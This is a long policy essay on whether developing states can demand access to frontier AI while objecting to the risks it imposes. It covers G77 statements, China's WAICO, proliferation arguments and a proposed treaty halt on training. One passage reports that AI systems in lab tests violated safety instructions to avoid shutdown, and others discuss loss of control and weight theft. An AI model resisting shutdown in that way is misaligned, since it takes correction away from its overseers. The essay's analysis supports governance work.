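# Can developing states demand access to frontier AI and object to the risks it imposes on them?

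## What developing states ask for and what they object to

Developing states ask for a larger share of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning more chips and models and the money and skills to use them. Some of these states, along with researchers and campaigners who support them, also object that a few companies and governments expose developing states to dangers they never agreed to. A critic can fairly ask why a state would want more of a technology it considers dangerous, and whether wanting more weakens its objection.

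The developing states discussed here are the countries that negotiate at the United Nations as the Group of 77, which has grown to more than 130 members since 1964. China works with the group, and they issue joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". China is also a leading AI developer, which matters when interpreting those statements.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. Training a model and running it for users both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

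A country can access a model in two main ways. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and the customer sends it requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor use and cut it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Capacity-building is help with skills, institutions and infrastructure so that a country can use, test and govern AI itself. Benefit sharing is broader and covers any deliberate effort to give other countries AI resources, access to models or a share of the profits. Governments can also restrict technology through export rules, which may sort countries into tiers and give every country in a tier the same rights to buy chips or use models.

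The complaint concerns imposed risk, a chance of serious harm that one party's activity creates for others who did not agree to it.

### The Group's requests

The Group of 77 and China set out its position during the first half of 2026, while the UN prepared its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The first statement, G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), was made on 13 January and called for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". Later statements have the same title, so this section identifies them by date.

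The G77's statement of 8 May 2026, which Uruguay's delegation delivered, contains the fullest list of requests. The Group asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to data, computing resources and "foundational models", the large general systems on which other applications are built. It also asked for technology transfer on fair terms and stronger financing, and insisted that developing countries must not remain mere consumers of AI. It complained that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, infrastructure and computing power. That description understates China's share, since China holds more compute than any country except the United States.

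The Group also objected to restrictions. In its statement of 8 April 2026, the G77 asked the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build and benefit from AI. Diplomats use this phrase for sanctions and similar steps that a state takes without UN backing. A month later, the Group used broader and milder wording, saying that measures that restrict technology flows risk widening the divide and "must be carefully examined". It named no country or rule. American controls on advanced chips are the obvious example, and China is their main target, so it is hard to tell how far the request reflects China's needs rather than those of poorer members.

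In its statement of 13 May 2026, the G77 tied its requests to the safety agenda. It argued that talk of accountability and oversight is meaningful only alongside concrete efforts to close the technological divide, including technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", that is, on better terms than the market offers.

The G77 took a softer tone in Geneva. Its statement of 6–7 July 2026 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed four areas of work. The Group wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, the UN's proposals for voluntary financing to be put into operation, the Dialogue to connect policy talk to practical partnerships, and UN bodies to coordinate better. It did not repeat the May demand for non-discriminatory access to models or the call to examine restrictive measures. Instead, it argued that the next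 divide will be more about the capacity to shape and govern AI than about access. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs took up the same theme in their summary of the meeting, which delegations from 163 countries attended.

### What the Group has to say about safety

On 8 May the Group spoke of "profound risks", naming deeper inequality, algorithmic bias, opaque systems, misuse for surveillance and manipulation, and the erosion of minority languages. It added that voluntary approaches cannot deal with systemic risks on their own. Five days later the Group called for meaningful human oversight and stronger accountability of private companies, and noted with concern that AI capabilities are concentrating in a few countries and corporations. It also raised the environmental impact of data centres, which consume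 energy and water and depend on critical minerals. The Group had pointed out in April that these minerals often come from the Global South (loosely, the developing world). In July the Group gave safety one short paragraph, mostly a list of principles, ending with a request for support so that all countries can implement them.

None of the Group's five statements mentions catastrophic risks, such as losing control of AI systems, AI that helps someone build a weapon, or any large-scale disaster. The omission is most striking in the July statement, because the UN's scientific panel on AI had published a report warning of catastrophic outcomes a few days earlier. The Group welcomed that report and cited it at some length, but only for its findings on concentration and unequal access.

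The Group of 77's lack of objection to catastrophic risk probably reveals little about what individual members think. A bloc of this size can adopt only language that nearly all its members accept, and China, as a frontier developer, has little reason to press for language about the dangers of frontier development. Still, anyone who wants to show that developing states object to catastrophic risk has to cite individual governments rather than the Group of 77.

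### Governments that object in their own name

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That count includes both rich and poor states and concerns of every kind.

The clearest individual case is Barbados, which co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. An interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if its AI agent (a system that plans and acts by itself) broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should hold a "kill switch" to shut out the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and added that the power to stop the models must be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's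 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Under hosted access the provider normally holds the off switch, but Mottley wants the buyer to have one too.

At the same summit, Mottley made the other demand, that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, to give countries a basic level of compute. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports both points. Mottley tied the two demands together, saying that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026).

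There is less evidence of Barbados's position on catastrophic risk. Xinhua also reports that Mottley said participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This seems to be the call that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had issued, which Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions. If so, a developing state publicized and advanced a proposal written by two of the world's richest countries.

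Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made the complaint more angrily. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a few big technology firms were pushing "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing both the UN and the scientific panel it had set up, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Although Lula did not specify the harm he feared, he was in effect objecting to imposed risk, since he criticized how the companies building frontier AI behave and the fact that no one else has a say in it.

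Other governments have focused on war. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in 2025 that the recent conflict with India had involved autonomous munitions, which he took as a sign of the dangers AI can pose, according to the UN's *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Such weapons do not necessarily contain a frontier model. A minister from the Maldives addressed both access and risk in one speech to the Council, saying that computing capacity can empower even the smallest nations but that AI also threatens to bring surveillance, repression and faster armed conflict, as reported in the MFR's *Maldives calls for responsible global governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

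In these speeches, several developing states publicly object to specific risks that others create for them, such as cyberattacks, weapons and corporate impunity. Explicit talk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control comes mostly from elsewhere, including from AI developers.

### Capacity first, or safety first

The UN's consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call this a split and ask how global bodies should order the two priorities.

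The published ranking sorts respondents by type, not region, so it cannot show whether the South puts growth first while the North worries more about risk. Its "governments" group includes wealthy states as well as developing ones. The ranking shows which theme came out on top in each group, but not that governments regard safety as unimportant, because each respondent could pick up to four priority themes and a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. Governments are also not the only ones concerned with capacity-building. The Global South Alliance's submission, GSA (2026), suggested building on the proposed Global Fund on AI and drawing up a roadmap for capacity-building.

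### Who holds the compute and who bears the risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, provides the factual background to both demands. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Panel estimated that the United States houses 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and all other countries, rich and poor, the remaining 10%. Model production is nearly as concentrated. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total.

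The compute figures understate what people in other countries can use, because they only show where machines are located, and a firm in Accra can rent time on chips in Virginia. But the machines' owner, or the government where they are located, can cut off that access. The Panel writes that being able to withdraw compute brings "coercive power."

The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Even governments that have experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Developers also decide how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back, and no outside body verifies the decision. Developing states share these problems with richer ones, but they are less involved in setting the rules. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major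 discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

Exposure to risk is also uneven. The Panel judges the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it relies on foreign software and has less capacity to absorb and repair damage. Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards that developers design around American or European habits may miss local ones. The Panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in a local language.

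These findings support both demands. They show why a state would want its own compute and testing skills, and that others make decisions about its safety without involving it. The Panel also cautions that access to AI tools alone does not bring equal benefit, because the gains depend on skills, data and institutions that many countries lack.

### Risk from development and risk from spread

"The risk of frontier AI" covers two quite different dangers, and much of the dispute turns on which one a speaker has in mind.

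Risk from development arises where frontier AI is built, regardless of who else uses it. A company could lose control of a system during training or internal use, have a serious accident, or have its model weights stolen. The Panel reports that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Its follow-up brief in September 2026 warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also told the UN that month that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a possible risk to humanity as a whole, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A country with no data centres and no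 subscriptions bears this risk like any other, so declining the technology does not protect it.

Risk from spread grows as more people and states hold or use a capability, and the standard worry is misuse. A model that can find flaws in software or explain laboratory procedures is more dangerous when a million people can query it than when a hundred can, and even more dangerous when users can remove its safeguards, as they can with open weights. Each new holder adds some danger, including a developing state that gains access.

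When the UN announced the report, Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (UN, 2026).

Risk from development and risk from spread overlap in places. When weights are stolen, a failure at the developer leads to spread. A state that received enough chips to train its own frontier model would become a new source of risk from development. Mottley's hacked bank could be either, depending on whether the agent acted against its instructions or a criminal was directing it. The central cases are still clear enough. A government can object to risk from development without asking anyone to restrict its own access. It would have more trouble explaining why it objects to risk from spread while asking for a capability to spread further.

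### Three charges of inconsistency

Critics who find the two demands inconsistent may mean any of three things, and answering one does not answer the others.

One criticism is that the two demands cannot both be met. Keeping frontier AI under tight control means withholding the most dangerous models from some states, which would be impossible if every state had to have access to every model on equal terms. The Panel expects national security considerations to keep the most powerful models restricted. The strength of this criticism depends on what "access" covers. Read literally, the Group's phrase about non-discriminatory access to foundational models is open to it, but a regional pool of chips for universities and hospitals is not, nor is a right to see safety tests. The criticism may therefore apply to the May wording but not to what most governments would settle for.

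Another charge is that developing states give up their right to object to AI's risks when they ask for its benefits. On this view, someone who lobbies for a share of a factory's profits can hardly protest about its smoke, because seeking a share means accepting the factory and what comes with it. Counting chips cannot settle this, because the charge depends on whether asking for a share amounts to agreeing to the risk. That seems doubtful when the person would breathe the smoke either way, just as developing states would face the risk from AI development with or without access. The charge is stronger for risk from the spread of AI, since a state asking for access would be adding to that risk.

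The remaining charge is that meeting the first demand, for access, increases the danger named in the second. More holders mean more chances of misuse, and some of them will have weak security. New customers also add to the risk from development, because their revenue pays for the next round of frontier training. A state could be within its rights to make both demands and still end up worse off if both succeeded. But access could also make a state safer. In April 2026 Anthropic let a select group of organisations use Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, so that defenders could patch their systems before attackers had anything comparable. A country outside such a group may be less safe for having been left out. Which effect is larger will differ between a shipment of chips, a hosted model, a set of published weights and a trained inspector, so the charge has to be tested separately for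 each.

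## The case for putting access first

A country also loses something by going without AI, and a count of the dangers of access leaves that out. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, focused on this loss at the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned that most developing countries lack the means to build, govern or benefit from AI and risk deepening their dependence on foreign systems. It went further than the Group of 77 in wanting technology transfer to be mandatory.

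BRICS, a political grouping whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had taken a similar position at its Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. According to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*, the leaders held that every country, whatever its wealth, must be able to use and benefit from AI and keep the right to shape its own AI policy. Their guidelines exclude military uses.

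Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make this case most angrily in a joint statement that CIPESA (2026), an African internet-policy organisation, published in July. They argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because the South supplies minerals, land, water and cheap labour but has no say in the result. They want global commitments to pay for locally led AI in the South, and a public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly. But they also want developers to follow the precautionary principle, and they call for a moratorium on products such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons.

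A fair reconstruction of the reasoning behind these positions runs as follows:

1. AI can soon bring large gains in health, farming, schooling and public services.
2. Countries that adopt it late will fall behind and stay behind.
3. If a poor country held back, frontier development would continue at the same pace.
4. Past controls on technology protected those who already had it.
5. So exclusion harms developing countries more than access does, and access should come first.

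### Gains that have already appeared

Most of the evidence for near-term gains comes from small trials. In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant that checked their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one, but the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared. In Benin City, Nigeria, World Bank researchers ran a randomised trial of after-school sessions in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Six weeks of sessions raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for a school programme. India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure any effect on their harvests.

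The models in these trials are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results may understate what is now possible. But the trials also make a demand for *frontier* AI harder to justify, because specialised weather models produce the monsoon forecasts and cheap general models now match the one in the Nairobi clinics. Danish (2026), an officer at the South Centre, asks for access to both frugal and frontier AI in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*. He notes that "frugal" AI systems can widen access, and he wants the UN's scientific panel to track who can use frontier models. The trials support his case for frugal systems better than his case for frontier models.

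Estimates of how much whole economies will gain are forecasts. In an earlier paper, *AI and the Global South*, Danish (2026) concedes that the vast majority of predictions about AI's effects on jobs, economies and societies have yet to come true.

### Falling behind

According to Danish, a government that moves too fast takes on risks it does not understand, while one that moves too slowly stifles innovation, misses the productivity gains and gets left behind. He fears that developing countries will become long-term suppliers of data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere. The timing matters because more than a billion young people will enter these countries' workforces over the next decade.

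Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In their model, better preparation and access narrowed the gap but were unlikely to close it. These results support the fear that poorer countries will fall behind, but they also suggest that access would solve only part of the problem.

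The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri traced the spread of technologies over two centuries and found that the delay before a new technology reaches poor countries has shrunk, but the gap in how intensively countries use it has grown. They attribute the twentieth century's divergence in incomes to that growing gap. This suggests that adopting a technology late does less damage than using it little. Latecomers also sometimes skip a stage, as African countries did when they took up mobile phones without first building landline networks. AI could turn out differently if early leaders use it to speed up their own research and pull further ahead, but the claim that latecomers will stay behind permanently is still a forecast.

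### What one country's restraint would change

The claim about restraint rests on where compute and investment are now concentrated. If Cameroon bought no AI, no laboratory would delay a training run. Only a tenth of the compute that the UN panel counted is outside the United States and China. Global investment in AI has passed $1.5 trillion, according to Danish, and remains concentrated in a few large economies.

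Any emitter can make the same excuse about climate change, that its own share is small, but the excuse fails there because the small shares add up to a large part of the problem. Low-income countries' contributions to frontier AI development remain small even when combined, since a boycott by all of these countries would remove very little of the money and hardware that drive it.

But this holds only for risk from development. Even a poor country's restraint can reduce risk from spread. The argument is therefore a good reason for a state not to abstain from AI in general, but a much weaker reason to demand a model that helps its users attack computer networks.

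### Who past controls protected

Developing countries have reason to distrust restrictions justified by the common good. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals and forbade all other parties to acquire one. Around 2000, patented HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient a year, and many people died while patents kept the drugs unaffordable. In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 a year.

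Patents restricted access to HIV drugs to protect the incumbents' revenue, not because the drugs were too dangerous to share. The nuclear treaty also favoured incumbents, but it probably made the world safer, including for states that gave up the bomb. A control can be unfair and still reduce danger, so evidence that incumbents gain from a restriction on AI does not show that the restriction is useless. It does justify asking for proof of the danger and for something in return.

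Recent diplomacy has strengthened the suspicion. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, while China offered cheap or free ones. In August, American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

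### China's offer

China has built an institution around the demand for access. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the signatories. India did not join, and The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons.

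Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined within weeks, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Yicai reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Sputnik. The organisation had not yet begun work, so for now its value to poor members lies in what it has promised.

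The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Xinhua's Chinese-language service lists capacity-building as a priority among the organisation's planned tasks, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The organisation would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it.

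Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, added China's own pledges the day after the signing. Over five years China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries, set up AI application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. Divided evenly among the Group of 77's more than 130 members, the training places come to fewer than 40 per country, or about eight a year. The weather system could matter more, because a government can use it without first building an AI industry.

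The founding agreement commits members to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but none of the functions listed above involves inspecting models or limiting how companies train them. In its Chinese-language report, Xinhua assures governments that joining will bring no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. That assurance makes membership attractive to a country worried about rules that others write. It also leaves China, the member with the most advanced models, free of new limits.

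China used firmer language at the conference that accompanied the signing. The chair's statement, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026), calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It calls on leading AI companies to be prudent in research and development, fit their models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It also proposes international arrangements for managing crises. The statement comes closer to addressing risk from development than anything in the Group of 77's statements, but it is not binding. In his speech, Xi also combined support for human control with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The phrase seems aimed at American export controls, though a developer could also use it to argue against safety restrictions.

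### What access cannot supply

The South Centre itself concedes the most common objection to the access-first view, writing that access "does not amount to inclusion" if people lack the means to use AI. Danish, too, warns that adoption can eliminate jobs without raising productivity.

Only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 94% in high-income countries, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union that Danish cites. The UN agency estimates that closing the gap by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion, including infrastructure, affordable devices and digital skills. A clinic without electricity or a school without a connection can't use even a free model.

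Even people already online may not gain. When researchers gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp, average business performance did not improve. Owners who were already doing well gained, while struggling owners did worse, apparently because they sought advice on harder problems. If this pattern holds elsewhere, access on its own could widen gaps within poor countries.

Public money is also short. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that they often measure its full budgetary cost poorly. He thinks these countries can still adopt AI if they improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use it productively. This weakens the case for buying a national stock of advanced chips, but it does little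 to weaken the case for access, since businesses cannot adopt tools that suppliers refuse to sell them.

### Dependence on the supplier

Access can also create a new risk by making users dependent on the provider. A hospital that relies on a hosted model can lose it if the provider cuts off access. The South Centre asks for open-source AI partly to avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". Providers can't cut off access to open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers, but users still depend on others for chips, updates and the next model.

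Joining WAICO does not remove the dependence either, because equal votes do not change who owns the data centres. According to Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, the agreement gives each member one vote in a council that decides by consensus where it can. She asks whether the organisation will turn the Global South's numbers into technological power or widen the space for Chinese influence. A small state probably does better with two suppliers than with one. Xinhua stresses that WAICO members may go on cooperating with outsiders, but the reported American letter would make that harder.

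### The risk that access leaves in place

Advocates of access say much less about the risks of developing AI. The South Centre's seven demands mention safety once, in a request that developing countries help set standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. The coalitions' proposed moratorium covers the sale and use of systems that threaten human rights, but it would not stop a laboratory from training a system it could not control.

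Advocates for putting access first conclude that exclusion is the greater harm. Access can reduce the losses from exclusion, but it leaves the chance of a frontier catastrophe roughly unchanged. Whether those losses exceed the expected harm from a catastrophe depends on how likely one is, which the advocates don't estimate.

Developing states may be able to decide what to ask for first by considering what they can influence. A health minister can put a diagnostic tool into clinics next year but has almost no influence over a training run in California or Hangzhou. It makes sense for her to pursue access even if she thinks the training run is a greater danger than going without the tool. This reasoning is weaker for governments that negotiate as a bloc. More than a hundred of them acting together can press for safety rules that none could obtain alone, so one minister's lack of influence does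 not justify leaving safety out of their demands.

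## The case for limiting the spread of frontier AI

Researchers who want to limit the spread of frontier AI argue that each new holder increases the danger to everyone, while advocates of access assume that a poor country can gain the technology without making the world much more dangerous. Poor countries have particular reason to care about this danger, since they have fewer doctors to contain an engineered disease and fewer engineers to restore a hacked power grid.

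Barnett and Scher (2025) make the most alarmed version of this argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think the present course is likely to lead to human extinction. They list proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many actors, among the factors that make catastrophe more likely.

### How spread adds to the danger

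The simplest way that spread increases risk is through misuse. Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, through malice or carelessness, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 5% with five holders and about 39% with fifty. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the overall risk rises with each additional holder, however careful the average holder is.

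Some of the relevant abilities already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for them, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models are better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in biology and chemistry. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

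Frontier AI can also spread through theft. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett and Scher judge that AI projects, including the leading American ones, fall far short of the security needed to keep out a determined state. A ministry with a smaller security budget would probably do worse, and a thief needs to break into only the least secure site that holds a copy. This matters for governments that want a foreign model to run in a data centre on their own soil, because that, unlike an ordinary subscription, puts a copy of the weights there.

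Spread also makes it harder to agree on a halt or on common rules. Each state that could train a frontier model would want proof that the others were complying, and the number of pairs of states that would have to check each other rises from one with two states to 45 with ten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few states that refused to let others track their chips, but not with a large stock of untracked hardware.

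Finally, models that can do AI research could speed up this spread. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that running one takes only a few. Someone with a copy could use it to search for cheaper training methods, and each discovery would let more people train dangerous models. Barnett and Scher therefore worry about the spread of research-capable models even if they are otherwise harmless.

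This last mechanism is weaker for poor countries than it first appears. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), new algorithms have made training tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers with the most compute, but have helped small developers far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that better algorithms from automated research would not produce large advances until developers had enough training compute to use them. A university with a model capable of research and 200 chips would therefore gain much less than a laboratory with 100,000.

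### Leaders first, everyone else later

Even if nobody stole or shared a model, its capabilities would spread as training became cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this process with a simple formula. A developer who spends an amount *i* on compute can buy *h(i)* operations, which depends on hardware prices. Those operations yield performance *p = a(h(i))*, where *a* reflects the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

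Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

Their example follows a "Capability X" as it reaches three kinds of developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory can spend $1 billion on training, a national programme $10 million and a university group $100,000. Training a model with Capability X costs $10 billion at first, and the cost falls tenfold each year.

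| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Who can afford it | What the laboratory's $1 billion buys, compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | One-tenth as much |
| 1 | $1 billion | The laboratory | The same |
| 3 | $10 million | The national programme too | 100 times as much |
| 5 | $100,000 | The university group too | 10,000 times as much |

By the time the national programme has Capability X, the laboratory may have Capability Y, which nobody else can match. The length of the lag depends on the rate of decline. The national programme trails the laboratory by just over four years if the decline is threefold a year, by two years if it is tenfold, and by little more than one if it is sixtyfold.

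A developing state is exposed when only a few foreign companies have a new AI capability, and again later, when almost anyone who might attack it has that capability too. Pilz and colleagues see the time in between as a chance to prepare, because the leading companies can use their better models to build defences.

Whether a lead in AI protects anyone depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) proves that when a measure of performance has a maximum, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, models on a fixed budget eventually catch up with models on an exponentially growing one. If the measure has no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute. The same distinction applies to misuse. A terrorist who wants to make a known pathogen needs only a model good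 enough for that job, and better models elsewhere do not make the job harder. A defender's lead may matter more when attacker and defender compete over the same computer network.

### What has happened since 2023

The compute and money needed for a given AI capability have kept falling, though researchers disagree about the rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, finds that the training compute needed falls severalfold each year, but its author distrusts the exact figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using models at a given level of benchmark performance also falls, by a factor of five to ten a year.

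The delay before open-weight models match the leading models is a rough measure of how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The delay is longer for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI found six to seven months in October 2026. These figures may understate the delay. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are not public.

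The leaders have stayed ahead, as Pilz and colleagues expected, but most other users did not have to wait until they could afford to train a model themselves. A few well-funded companies, many of them Chinese, trained models and published the weights. Refusing to sell chips to Kenya would not have stopped those companies from doing so.

### From guarded weights to a global halt

The mildest proposals would keep the weights of advanced models from spreading. Pilz and colleagues want developers to share weights only with responsible researchers instead of publishing them. Barnett and Scher want the weights secured against even the most capable states. Developing states could still use hosted models and any open weights already in circulation, but without new frontier weights they would depend more on providers.

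Other limits apply to hardware, such as the American chip rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. Barnett and Scher go further and propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Building it would not stop any work immediately. A developing state could still own a large cluster, but other governments would need to know where it was and be able to check its use.

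Barnett and Scher hope that governments would then use the switch to halt frontier development, possibly for decades. They expect narrow systems for biology and medicine to remain available during a halt. They also suggest that an agreement could provide for sharing the benefits of existing AI, but leave the details as an open research question.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for such a halt. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Owners would have to move any cluster into a monitored facility if it was more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would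 take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban.

A developing country that joined could keep using existing models, adapt them within a limit and train small ones of its own. It could also seek exemptions for uses such as medical technology. The clinic assistants and school chatbots in the trials described earlier could stay in use. The country would forgo any benefits from better general models, which could be a serious loss for a place with few doctors and teachers.

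The ban would bind the United States and China as well, so in that respect it is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposed governance is much less equal. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve every monitored training run, wherever it took place. Scher and colleagues propose encouraging other states to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips and might face sanctions.

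### How far the argument reaches

Most poor countries are nowhere near training a frontier model. A regional pool of a few hundred chips would not create a new frontier developer, and it would hardly complicate a halt if its owners declared where the chips were. But the Group of 77 also includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can afford far larger clusters. A cluster's size and security are better guides to its danger than its owner's status as a developing state.

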